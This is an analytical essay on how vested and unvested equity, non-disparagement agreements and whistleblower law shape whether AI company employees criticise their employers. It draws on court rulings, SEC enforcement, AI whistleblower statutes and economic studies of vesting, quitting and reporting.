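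SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which took over his AI company xAI in 2026, has reserved broader powers over its employees' shares. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX could buy back vested shares within six months of an employee's departure. It could also bar current and former staff from tender offers if they had been dishonest towards the company or broken its written policies. If it dismissed someone for cause, it could take back the shares without payment. None of these terms mentions criticism, but an employee cannot rule out that managers would treat it as a breach of policy. The report predates the merger, so the rules for xAI's researchers may differ.

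Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind barred some of its staff in Britain from joining a competitor for up to a year after leaving, during which Google kept paying them. Such a ban does not prohibit criticism, and a year's pay without work might even give a critic time to write. But former staff have a reason not to provoke the company while it is still paying them.

### The effect of a threat that nobody carried out

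OpenAI may never have cancelled any vested units, but that is poor evidence that the threat was harmless, because a company never has to carry out a threat that frightens everyone into silence.

Suppose an employee has $5 million in vested units and sees a one-in-twenty chance that OpenAI would cancel them if she criticised it. Her expected loss is $250,000, and in the bond model she stays quiet unless speaking is worth more than that to her. Altman's assurance in May 2024 would have lowered her estimate of that chance, but someone who left in 2022 had no such assurance. Her contract allowed cancellation, and the secrecy clause made it hard to ask earlier leavers whether OpenAI had ever cancelled anyone's units.

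*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists more than 500 people who may have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly reported their release when the post appeared, about a week after OpenAI's message. A week is too soon to conclude much, and many of the others may have had nothing to say.

Two of those who did reply cast doubt on the idea that money kept people quiet. One had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still purely a non-profit, and had no equity to lose. When the company released him from the non-disparagement promise, he at first told nobody, because he thought he still had to keep secret the agreement he had signed. He spoke about it only after asking the personnel department for permission.

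Barnes had signed the release too. She recalled that fear of financial penalties never affected her decisions. She wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so AI companies would trust her with confidential information, and she assumed reasonable, factual criticism was allowed anyway. She thinks researchers hold back mainly because of confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over them and their colleagues, and a wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

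Her account is a serious objection to the view that the equity clause silenced people, but it has limits. She had sold all her units the year before and was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take them back or stop her from selling, so the threat probably had little effect on her. The people it frightened most were also the least likely to say so on a public forum.

The clause provoked dissent once it became public. An employee who resigned in early June 2024 wrote on OpenAI's internal messaging system that the news had shocked and angered him, and that the leadership's response had completely broken his trust. CNBC reported that he asked Altman how anyone could trust him to develop powerful AI safely when Altman had failed at the much more basic task of not threatening departing staff.

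## What the law lets an employer withhold, and whom it protects

OpenAI has said it never cancelled a former employee's vested units, so no court has had to decide whether it could. The closest rulings concern bankers, a plant manager and an employee of a mobile games company.

An employee who leaves before a vesting date loses shares she did not yet own. Forfeiture of vested shares is harder to justify because she has done the work, so it requires a condition in the contract, such as a promise not to join a competitor. In a clawback, the company demands the return of shares she has already received, or the money if she has sold them.

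These losses also differ in who has to sue. An employee must sue to get shares the company withholds, but the company must sue her to claw back money she has already received, and meanwhile she can use that money to pay a lawyer.

### Unvested shares and dismissal in California

David Schachter, a stockbroker, took 5% of his 1995 pay in discounted company stock that would vest after two years. When he resigned in March 1996, he lost all 82 shares and the pay that had bought them. He sued under a California rule that requires employers to pay all earned wages when someone leaves. The California Supreme Court ruled against him in *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). The judges accepted that the stock was a form of wage, but he had agreed that he would earn it only by staying two years.

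A researcher who resigns in protest from a California company therefore has little claim to her unvested shares, however good her reasons. A researcher who is fired without cause may have a stronger claim. The California Supreme Court noted that Citigroup's plan returned the cash to anyone fired without cause, and that contract law forbids one party to prevent the other from completing a bargain. It cited state labour officials' view that someone fired without valid cause may be owed a proportionate share of a promised bonus. But the court did not need these points to decide the case, and many share grants end when the job does.

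Employees dismissed "for cause" can also lose vested options. The games company Skillz hired Shah in 2015 for less cash and more options. He would have three months to exercise his vested options if dismissed without cause, but they would expire that day if he was dismissed for cause, according to CalChamber's *Stock Options Are Not “Wages” in California* (2024). In January 2018 he told the founders that he might leave unless they promoted him. Skillz dismissed him, claiming cause. A jury awarded him about $11.6 million for the lost options, which implied that it found no legitimate cause, according to the legal blog Employment Law Worldview.

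The trial judge cut the jury's award, and both sides appealed. In 2024 an appeal court set the damages at $6.7 million, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024). The court also held that options are not wages under California's Labor Code, so Shah could not recover punitive damages. He got his money six years after his dismissal. The ruling is a weak deterrent, because a company that wrongly cancels a critic's options may have to pay only if the critic sues, and then little more than the options were worth.

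Schachter's restricted stock counted as a wage, but Shah's options did not. A restricted stock unit falls somewhere between them because it is a promise of a share, without the votes and dividends that come with owning one. Neither ruling settles how California wage law treats these units.

### Forfeiture and clawback in Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, but both are Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts are unusually reluctant to interfere with contracts. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024). Cantor, a financial firm, paid departing partners part of what they were owed in four yearly instalments, and stopped paying if they competed with it. Six partners resigned in 2010 and 2011 and joined rivals within a year. Each lost between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million.

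A lower court struck down the clause as an unreasonable restraint of trade, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that the partners were free to take a competing job if they gave up the money, and they chose the job. Documents in the case suggest that Cantor used the clause to withhold payments from about 40% of former partners. Many people evidently left for rivals anyway, though a rival bank can offer compensation that a campaign group can't.

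The Delaware Supreme Court went further later that year in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2024). Rutledge managed a plant for a car-parts company on a salary of $109,000 and received restricted stock units over several years. In 2021 he resigned and joined a competitor, and LKQ demanded the proceeds of shares he had already sold, going back eight years. The court advised that its approach in Ainslie's case also applied to stock units and to money already received. It left open whether courts should review a clawback so long and so ruinous that an unsophisticated employee had no real choice. According to the law firm Ogletree, a federal court then sent the case back for a decision on whether Rutledge had broken the agreement, regardless of whether its terms were reasonable.

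A contract like Rutledge's lets the employer reclaim even the cash from share sales. Ruth, the invented researcher with $360,000 from a tender offer, has liquid wealth only if her grant contains no such clause.

Both rulings concerned people who left by choice and then competed. The doctrine applies only to voluntary departures, so a dismissed researcher could argue that it does not cover her. Neither case decided whether a company may take shares from a critic. Cantor's agreement did forbid disparaging comments to the media, and it gave the managing partner "sole and absolute discretion" to decide whether someone had broken that promise, but the court ruled only on competition. A company could argue that a critic also chooses between speaking and keeping the money. That argument is weaker because the judges were reassured that Cantor's clause did not deprive the public of anyone's services,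 while a penalty that silences a critic deprives the public of a warning.

Another part of the Ainslie case comes closer to what OpenAI did. Cantor withheld a separate payment from Brad Ainslie because he refused to sign a release of legal claims. The lower court sided with the firm, and nobody appealed that point. The release did not concern criticism, but the result suggests that a Delaware company can require a signature before paying money it owes if the original agreement allows it. Delaware law also lets the founding agreements of partnerships and limited liability companies impose penalties and forfeitures that it would not allow in an ordinary contract. OpenAI issued its old units through a limited liability company.

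California courts take the opposite view of forfeiture for competing. State law also bars most employers from requiring people who live and work in California to give up the protection of California law as a condition of employment, unless the employee's own lawyer negotiated the contract. An ordinary researcher in San Francisco is therefore probably safer than Rutledge was, though a star recruit who used a lawyer may have less protection.

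### Agreements that impede reports to the SEC

Since August 2011, Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, has barred anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report breaks the rule, and so does threatening to enforce one.

The largest early penalty came in the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023). D. E. Shaw, a hedge fund manager, had required about 400 departing employees to sign a release stating that they had made no complaint to any government agency. In return they received deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. Some contracts required people who did not sign to return deferred pay and cover the firm's legal costs. In 2017 the firm told all staff by email that they were free to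 contact regulators, but it kept using the release until June 2023. The SEC knew of one former employee whom the firm's terms had at first discouraged from coming forward.

D. E. Shaw paid $10 million without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was more than twenty times the previous record under the rule, according to NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement*. The regulator objected to the wording of the release, but not to making pay depend on signing one. The firm kept that condition and used a new release that told people they could go to regulators. An AI company could presumably make pay depend on signing a similar release.

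The rule also applies to private companies. The law firm Seward & Kissel notes that the SEC brought a case in 2023 against Monolith Resources, which had no listed shares.

In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to apply the rule to OpenAI. Their letter to the SEC's chair followed a formal complaint, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reports their allegations that OpenAI's agreements barred staff from reporting securities violations to the SEC and made them give up any whistleblower award. The second allegation looks stronger, because OpenAI's 2024 exit papers did allow people to give information to agencies, and the SEC had since 2016 been fining companies for making staff waive awards.

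Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Sam Altman, expressing concern that the agreements might be stifling disclosures the law protects (Grassley, 2024). The SEC appears never to have brought a public case against OpenAI over the agreements. That is poor evidence that they were lawful, because the SEC does not usually announce investigations that it drops.

Even if strictly applied, the rule would help only some dissenters, because it protects reports about securities. A researcher who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon has nothing to report to the SEC unless the company has also misled investors about that risk.

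### Laws that protect AI whistleblowers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the developers of the most powerful models. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York rely on section 740 of the state's general Labor Law. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive now covers breaches of its AI Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would create US federal protection. Listed companies are also subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

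| Law | Whom it protects | For disclosing what | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
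| New York section 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | In force; the RAISE Act's duties on developers start in January 2027 |
| EU directive | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | The company, authorities and sometimes the public | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |
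| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | AI-related breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | Still a proposal |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | In force |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, defining it as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Its whistleblower protections also leave out most technical staff. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents must rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

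On the other hand, SB 53 makes some broken promises illegal. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee in a job the act covers can report that her company skipped a test it promised to run. Without the act, skipping the test might have been only bad practice.

Sarbanes-Oxley also protects people who report that they think a company has deceived its shareholders. It has covered Anthropic's staff since the company listed in November 2026. Suppose a researcher there believes the company has told investors its safeguards work when internal tests show they don't. She can report this to her manager or a federal agency as suspected fraud, and if the company punishes her, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. Her contract cannot waive this right. But if she thinks the prospectus describes the danger accurately and the company should stop anyway,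 she has no fraud to report.

OpenAI took a first step towards the same obligations when it filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Grinstein (2026) in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*. A confidential draft does not bring a company under Sarbanes-Oxley, so employees gain the law's protection only when the company registers its shares. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 separately protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, including those at private companies, and doubles their back pay if they win a retaliation case.

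### Lost shares and lawful dangers

None of these laws mentions unvested shares. Sarbanes-Oxley comes closest to restoring them, because an employee who proves retaliation is entitled to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole". That should include shares that would have vested if she had kept her job. New York's law is nearly as broad, covering lost pay, benefits and "other remuneration". The EU directive requires full compensation but leaves the details to each country.

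SB 53 provides for legal fees and court orders but does not list the losses a company must compensate for. An early court order might be worth more than damages, since an employee who keeps her job also keeps vesting. The proposed federal act would double back pay, though a company would probably cite Shah's case to argue that options are not pay. The shares are also hard to value. In Shah's case, the jury's and the appeal court's figures for the same options differed by almost $5 million.

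All these remedies are for retaliation. A researcher who simply resigns usually hasn't suffered any, so no statute entitles her to the shares she forfeits. Jacob Coxon would have had no claim to his Anthropic grant under any of these laws.

A researcher's protection also depends on whom she tells. This could matter a great deal in the case Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*. Safety researchers are the most likely to qualify for protection under SB 53. The act bars a company from punishing them for taking evidence of a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, but it does not protect them if they send the same evidence to a journalist. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. Only the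 EU directive protects some disclosures to the public. These must concern a breach of law, and usually either the authorities must have failed to act or the danger must be imminent or obvious.

The law protects employees least when they publicly warn about something legal. Suppose Ruth trains models, has no safety duties, and comes to believe that the whole industry is building systems it will not be able to control. Her company follows its published framework and has described the risks to investors. If she writes about her belief in a newspaper, the company can probably dismiss her, and she would lose $2.4 million in unvested options that no statute would restore. In New York she could report her concern to a public body, but she would have to show that she reasonably believed the danger was "substantial and specific", and a general belief that AI is moving too fast may not be enough.

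## Whether people quit when money is released

Economists have measured how money affects quitting much more carefully than how it affects speaking out. Most people who quit have no warning to give, but the research on quitting is still relevant because someone who wants to criticise her employer freely usually has to leave first.

Researchers have studied whether people quit after early vesting, stock market listings and lottery wins. When options vest early, employees forfeit less by leaving, but those who stay are hardly richer than before. A lottery prize makes people richer without changing what they would forfeit by leaving. A listing lets employees turn shares into cash, but it also changes the company they work for. Early vesting should therefore make people leave if they were staying to keep their options, while a lottery prize should make them leave if they were staying because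 they lacked money.

### Executives whose options vested early

Comparing companies with long and short vesting periods can mislead. A board may lengthen vesting when rivals are trying to hire its executives, so unvested shares and departures could rise together even if the shares were holding people back. In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) identified companies that shortened vesting for a reason unrelated to who might leave.

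In December 2004 the body that sets US accounting rules adopted FAS 123-R, which made companies count stock options as an expense. The rule also covered options granted years earlier that were still unvested when it took effect. Companies could avoid the expense on these older options by letting them vest before that date, and 723 companies did. Their chief executives' options vested 19 months sooner on average, according to Jochem and colleagues. A chief executive who left could then keep another $0.8 million of options, about as much as a year's equity pay.

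The companies still chose whether to speed up vesting, and that choice could be linked to departures in other ways. A company short of cash might speed up vesting to avoid the charge and also lose its chief executive, or a board might release the options as a parting gift. The study therefore uses the month in which a company's financial year ends as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether the company speeds up vesting but has no other influence on whether its chief executive leaves.

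Companies whose financial year ended between June and December had to comply with the standard in 2005, and those whose year ended between January and May had until 2006. They had chosen their year-ends long before anyone proposed the standard. The first step is to estimate how much vesting a company would speed up because of the deadline alone. In a 2015 draft by Jochem and colleagues, about 18% of companies released options in the financial year before they had to comply, and almost none did so afterwards. The second step is to use that estimate, rather than what the company actually did, to explain whether its chief executive left in the following year. Departures rose first at the companies with the 2005 deadline and a year later at the others, as expected if unvested options hold people.

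A one-standard-deviation rise in the fraction of options released raised voluntary turnover among chief executives from 5% to 21.2% a year. In the draft, one standard deviation is about 12% of a company's outstanding options. Turnover in the wider group of top executives rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. The effect was larger for chief executives who would otherwise have waited longer and for those whose options were worth more.

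Several checks support the explanation. Outside directors, who held little unvested equity, did not leave in greater numbers. They probably would have if the companies had been in hidden trouble. Departures also rose among chief executives under 55, who are unlikely to retire, and at the most profitable companies, where dismissal is unlikely.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the draft's simple comparison of companies that released options with those that did not, chief executive turnover rises only from 5.7% to 7.4%. With the instrument, it rises to 18.8%. The draft attributes the gap to the instrument measuring the effect only at companies whose decision depended on the deadline, which may have been unusually sensitive. The comparison also depends on a small group, since only 472 of the 4,510 companies had a financial year ending between January and May. A simpler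 comparison over time in the draft shows turnover more than doubling. The fourfold rise is therefore probably near the top of the plausible range for an ordinary company.

Even a doubling suggests that rich people still care about unvested pay. The chief executives' unvested options made up only 18% of their total holdings in their own companies, so most of them were already wealthy. Releasing the options added little to that wealth, yet more of them left once they could take the options with them.

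The boards had done little to prevent these departures. On average, they did not make larger grants right after the old ones vested. They raised pay only after people left, by 11% for the remaining executives and 32% for newly hired chief executives, compared with companies that had lost nobody. A company that granted new shares before the old ones vested would presumably have lost fewer people.

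### Ordinary employees wait, then leave

Chief executives are few and unusual. *The option to quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) looked at companies that gave options to a broad range of staff. These options typically vest after three years.

Turnover fell by about two percentage points a year while the options were vesting. Aldatmaz and colleagues give the example of a company that normally loses 20% of its staff each year and where half the staff hold options. Turnover among the option holders would have to fall from 20% to about 16% to produce that drop. Turnover fell only when the stock market had done well since the grant. This makes it more likely that the options caused the fall, because options that have lost their value give employees no reason to stay. An earlier draft of *The Option To Quit* found a larger effect at companies that led their markets.

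The options delayed most of those departures but prevented few of them. In a company of 1,000, the estimates amount to about 60 fewer departures than usual over the first three years and about 52 more in the fourth, when the options have probably vested. The later rise therefore offsets 87% of the earlier fall. In the published abstract, the two are equal.

*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) directly measures the delay in quitting. It uses records of individual employees and a method called bunching, which infers how far people shift a decision to get past a threshold. The method estimates how many people would quit each month if vesting made no difference, then counts the extra departures just after the vesting date.

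Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 option holders normally quit each month, and in the weeks after a vesting date 40 more people quit than usual. That is four months of normal departures, so in the simplest version of the method, it is as if everyone who wanted to leave during the previous four months had waited for the date. The inference fails if something else that makes people quit, such as an annual bonus, falls on the same date. Gong and colleagues studied vesting dates whose timing was partly random, which makes such a coincidence less likely.

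One study found that the quitting rate rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting, so 10 departures a month would become 19 to 34. The estimated delay was three to five months. The pattern appeared only among people who quit voluntarily, and it was stronger when their options were worth more.

Senior people also wait for grants to vest. Angela Ahrendts announced in 2013 that she would leave the fashion company Burberry to run Apple's shops, but stayed for almost a year, until an £8 million grant had vested.

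A few months' delay matters little to someone moving to a better job, but it could matter a great deal to a dissenter. If a researcher objects to a model due for release in two months but waits four months for her shares to vest, her public warning will come after the release. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his vesting cliff, when these results suggest many people would have stayed. People who think a danger is urgent may well be less willing to wait than the average employee, but none of these studies can distinguish them from other employees.

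### Departures after a listing

Google warned investors in its 2004 IPO prospectus that many senior managers and key employees held fully vested options and might lack a financial reason to stay.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, tested how going public affects a company's inventors. Companies often go public when they are at their best, so inventors who leave afterwards might have left anyway. Bernstein compared technology companies that went public with ones that filed to do so but withdrew. He used the movement of the Nasdaq share index in the two months after filing as an instrument for going public, because a fall makes companies more likely to withdraw but should have little direct effect on what their inventors do over the next five years.

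In Bernstein's 2011 draft, inventors at companies that went public were 18% more likely to leave than those at companies that stayed private. The difference was 27.5% when he counted only people whose first patent elsewhere came at least three years after the IPO filing. Those who left the public companies had also produced more influential patents than those who stayed.

Bernstein tracked people through patents, counting an inventor as having left only if she patented something at the old company before the filing and at a different company afterwards. The method is sensible for studying innovation, but it misses the departures that matter most for dissent. An engineer who resigned to campaign against the company's products would not have been counted as leaving, and neither would one who retired.

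The wealth may not be the reason these inventors left. In *Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), Bernstein says his findings could mean either that early employees became rich enough to do something else or that they disliked working for a more bureaucratic company. One result in his draft favours the second explanation. Inventors were less likely to leave when the chief executive also chaired the board, which he takes as a sign that managers were better protected from investors' demands. It is hard to see why that protection should matter if inventors left only because they could afford to.

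Research on employees who leave to join new companies has the same ambiguity. Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2017), in *Going Entrepreneurial?*, used US Census Bureau employment records and Bernstein's instrument to follow staff at high-tech companies that filed to go public. On average, 4.7% of them moved to a start-up within three years. Completing the listing roughly quadrupled that share at companies whose listing plans depended on the market. It had no significant effect on the share who stayed or the share who moved to established companies.

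This is one of the few studies that tries to isolate the effect of employees' new wealth. Employees' shares should have gained most in industries whose share prices had risen strongly in the two years before the filing. If wealth makes people more willing to take risks, more employees should leave for start-ups after listings in those industries. The difference was not statistically significant in the whole sample. It was significant among men, but this is weak support because a result that appears in only one subgroup may be due to chance.

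Three years later, *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation* (Babina and colleagues, 2020) attributed the departures to managers of listed companies rather than to wealth. These managers face pressure for short-term profits and so have less use for people who like to experiment. The paper widened the sample to most industries and counted only people who became one of the five best-paid employees at a start-up. About 2.3% of staff did so on average, and a completed listing added roughly five percentage points. The effect was concentrated among younger and better-paid employees and was larger at high-tech companies, a description that fits most AI researchers.

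Anthropic's staff could plausibly leave for either reason after its listing in November 2026. But the instrument measures the effect at companies that would have withdrawn their listings in a bad market. The 2017 paper warns that companies with the strongest prospects may list regardless and be affected differently, and Anthropic looks more like one of those. The worker records in both papers also leave out California, where most of Anthropic's staff probably work.

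People also leave so often after a listing that a wave of resignations from a newly listed AI company would be poor evidence of discontent. In the 2017 sample, companies that completed a listing had kept only about 30% of their earlier staff three years after filing. Some of the rest had just moved to states the records did not cover, but many had changed jobs.

### Lottery winners

Lottery prizes show what cash does by itself. A winner's job, employer and unvested pay stay the same, and chance decides who wins.

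*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2017) compared Swedish lottery players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winners' earnings from work fell by about 1% of the prize per year. The fall began immediately, lasted for years and was similar across ages and education levels. A winner of $1 million would therefore earn about $10,000 less a year, which suggests that most winners kept working.

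Americans seem to respond more. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income*, Golosov, Graber, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) compared lottery winners with people who would win later. Each extra $100 of wealth lowered a household's annual earnings by about $2.30, so a $1 million prize would lower them by about $23,000 a year. Higher-income households reduced their earnings more.

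Both estimates are hard to extrapolate to the sums at AI companies. At the American rate, a $10 million windfall would lower earnings by $230,000 a year. Most people earn less than that, so an ordinary worker would have to stop working altogether, while a researcher on a salary of $500,000 would give up less than half their pay. Most of the prizes were far smaller than $10 million, so the real response to a windfall that large could be stronger or weaker.

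Chief executives were much more likely to leave when they were allowed to take an extra $0.8 million of options with them. In Sweden, a cash lottery prize of $0.8 million would have reduced a winner's earnings by only about $8,000 a year. Leaving a job and earning less are different outcomes, since a chief executive who moves to a rival may earn more than before, and a lottery winner who changes jobs may earn just as much. But the results suggest that, dollar for dollar, people's decisions to leave respond more to the conditions on their pay than to their wealth.

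That counts somewhat against the claim that wealth frees researchers to quit, but it doesn't show whether wealth frees them to dissent at work. A lottery winner who keeps her job may become much more willing to argue with her manager, and her earnings would not reflect the change. Wealth could likewise lead AI researchers to object more internally without any of them resigning.

### Larger grants, renewed every year

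AI researchers have much more at stake in dollars than the people in these studies, but the proportions are not so different. Unvested options made up 29% of the average top executive's holdings in the accounting study, and they make up about 27% of the $8.8 million that Ruth, the invented researcher, holds on listing day. If people judge a loss relative to what they have, she should respond to vesting much as those executives did. An early employee with $40 million of vested shares and $2 million still to vest has only about 5% of her holdings unvested, so her next vesting date probably matters little to her.

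Vesting schedules differ more than the proportions do. The waiting that Gong and colleagues measured requires a date when enough vests to be worth staying for. A cliff is such a date, but the smaller monthly vesting dates after it are not. With 1,000 options vesting each month at $200 each, Ruth earns $200,000 for every month she stays. She never reaches a natural moment to leave, so a delay of a few months could easily become one of several years.

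Renewed grants have a larger effect. Suppose a researcher receives $2 million of shares every January, each grant vests evenly over four years, and the share price stays constant. After a few years, she holds $5 million of unvested shares just after each new grant and $3 million just before the next, so she would forfeit at least $3 million whenever she left. Aldatmaz and colleagues found a surge of departures in the fourth year, but she would have no such reason to leave then, because her unvested amount never runs out. They suspect that repeat grants hid part of the surge in their own data.

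If the company stops giving her new grants, she holds $3 million of unvested shares after one year, $1.5 million after two, $0.5 million after three and nothing after four. If managers deny new grants to people who argue with them, the critics' financial reason to stay will weaken first. Research on options suggests that more of them would leave as their last shares vested.

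## Whether people report more when they have less to lose

Most people who resign have no accusation to make, so research on quitting is only indirect evidence about dissent. Lawsuits and regulators' files are more direct evidence, because they record employees who accused their employers of fraud, dangerous workplaces or harassment. Economists have used these records to study whether employees are less likely to report their company if they own a stake in it, and more likely if they have money to fall back on.

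### Options at companies that misreported

A company that exaggerates its profits usually has an inflated share price, and staff who hold its shares lose money when the truth comes out. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that share prices at large US companies accused of fraud fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the exposure. Options can lose much more of their value. If an employee has the right to buy shares at $10 and the price drops from $12 to $9.60, exercising her option would no longer earn her anything.

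Managers who are misreporting therefore have a reason to give ordinary staff more options. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined whether they do, using a sample of 663 companies that faced 784 shareholder lawsuits over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. They compared the options these companies gave ordinary staff with those given by control companies, and with the same companies' grants in years without violations.

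According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the accused companies granted options worth an average of 2.49% of their shares between the start of the misreporting and its discovery, compared with 1.62% at the control companies. Fortune (2017) reports an increase of only 14% during misreporting, so much of the gap between the two groups probably reflects other differences between the companies. Accused companies that avoided whistleblower allegations had granted 2.44%, compared with 1.37% at those that faced them.

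Comparing a company with itself in years when it did not misreport controls for anything permanent about the company, such as its industry or a tradition of paying in options, but not for things that change at the same time as the misreporting. For example, a company that runs short of cash may start paying staff in options and also start exaggerating its profits.

In a discussion published alongside the study, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and argued that further research had to rule out other explanations. One reason for doubt is that the sums are small. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and 5,000 ordinary employees. Grants equal to 1.37% of the shares would give each employee an average of 274 options, and grants equal to 2.44% would give each 488. If every option gains $10, the difference is $2,140 per person. That seems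 a small sum for keeping quiet about a fraud, although the few people who know about it may hold far more options.

The pattern could also arise because companies that treat their employees well grant them more stock options and give them fewer grievances to report outside the company. In that case, the options would not be the cause of the employees' silence.

A later study, *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019), tested some of the other explanations. It found that when ordinary staff received more options, companies did more to manipulate their reported profits. They did this by changing how they ran the business, as when a company postpones research spending to meet a profit target, rather than by adjusting the accounts. The link was weaker under close monitoring, and neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share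 price explained it. This makes it more plausible that options change how ordinary employees behave. But Holderness and colleagues did not study whistleblowing, so whether contented staff simply complain less remains open.

Call and colleagues may also understate the effect. Every company in their sample had been sued, so the data would omit any company where options silenced the workforce so completely that nobody discovered the fraud.

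If the options did keep people quiet, employees could have feared dismissal as well as a fall in the share price, because options granted during the misreporting would mostly still have been unvested and could be lost on dismissal. The distinction matters at AI companies, where long-serving staff often hold options with exercise prices far below the current share price. If an employee can buy shares at $3 and they trade at $80, a 20% fall in the share price cuts the value of her options by only about 21%, much less than if her exercise price were close to the market price. Dismissal would cost her all her unvested options.

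### Unemployment benefits and the cost of being fired

Unemployment benefits allow a cleaner test, because governments change them for reasons unrelated to whether a particular employer deserves a complaint. A worker who can claim more in benefits has less to lose if she is fired.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits in the United States and found that employees at individual workplaces sent more safety complaints to the regulator when benefits rose. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. The effects were concentrated at companies with poor employee relations, weak internal controls and weak monitoring, where retaliation was more likely. If the benefit increases had merely coincided with more dangerous workplaces, we would have less reason to expect complaints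 to rise mainly at those companies.

Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied a cut in benefits instead. In anonymous surveys, at least one in 28 American workers reports having been sexually harassed at work in the past year, but only one in 11,000 files a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. That is roughly one charge for every 400 people harassed. Fear of retaliation is a reasonable explanation for the gap. The share of harassment charges that also alleged retaliation rose from 52% in 2000 to 72% in 2015, and firing was the most common form.

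Their model resembles the bond model, in which an employee speaks only if doing so is worth more to her than the expected forfeit, but it spells out what she falls back on. A worker earns a wage w and suffers harassment that does her harm h. If she reports it, she has a probability p of winning, which brings compensation c and ends the harassment, and a probability f of being fired. After a firing she finds a new job at wage n with probability q, and otherwise lives on benefits b. She reports if

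pc + (1 − f)ph ≥ f[w − h − qn − (1 − q)b].

The left side is what she can expect to gain, and the right side is the chance of being fired multiplied by what it would cost her. Suppose she earns $40,000, would pay $5,000 to be rid of the harassment, and has a 40% chance of winning $12,000. She thinks she has a 50% chance of being fired and, if fired, a 50% chance of finding a job that pays $36,000. Her expected gain is $5,800. With benefits of $14,000, her expected loss is $5,000, so she reports. If the state halves the benefits, her expected loss rises to $6,750 and she does not report.

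North Carolina cut its unemployment benefits in July 2013 because its unemployment fund was close to insolvency. The state lowered the maximum payment from $535 to $350 a week and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20, so the most a worker could collect fell from about $14,000 to $7,000. It also tightened eligibility, and its workers lost access to a further 47 weeks of federal benefits.

Nobody can count unfiled charges, so Dahl and Knepper looked at the strength of the charges that workers did file. If workers become more reluctant to file, those with weaker or milder cases should stop first. The EEOC records a charge as having merit if the employer settles, if the complainant withdraws it after receiving some benefit, or if investigators find reasonable cause. After North Carolina cut its benefits, the share of its harassment charges with merit rose by seven percentage points, from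 a base of 21%, relative to southern states that did not change theirs. North Carolina and those states had followed similar trends before the cut, and the difference lasted at least three years.

Poorer complainants might accept settlements more readily, which would raise the merit rate without any change in who reports. But Dahl and Knepper got similar results when they separated settlements from findings of reasonable cause, so a greater willingness to settle is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

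A harder problem is that the number of charges in North Carolina barely changed. If fewer victims were willing to report, the number should have fallen. Dahl and Knepper answer that employers tolerate more harassment when workers are afraid to report it, and that the extra cases offset the missing ones. That is possible, but it means they inferred the fall in reporting from the merit rate and did not observe it. Results from other states partly support them. Georgia, which shortened its benefits by six weeks, had a similar rise in the merit rate, but five states with comparable cuts showed no consistent pattern.

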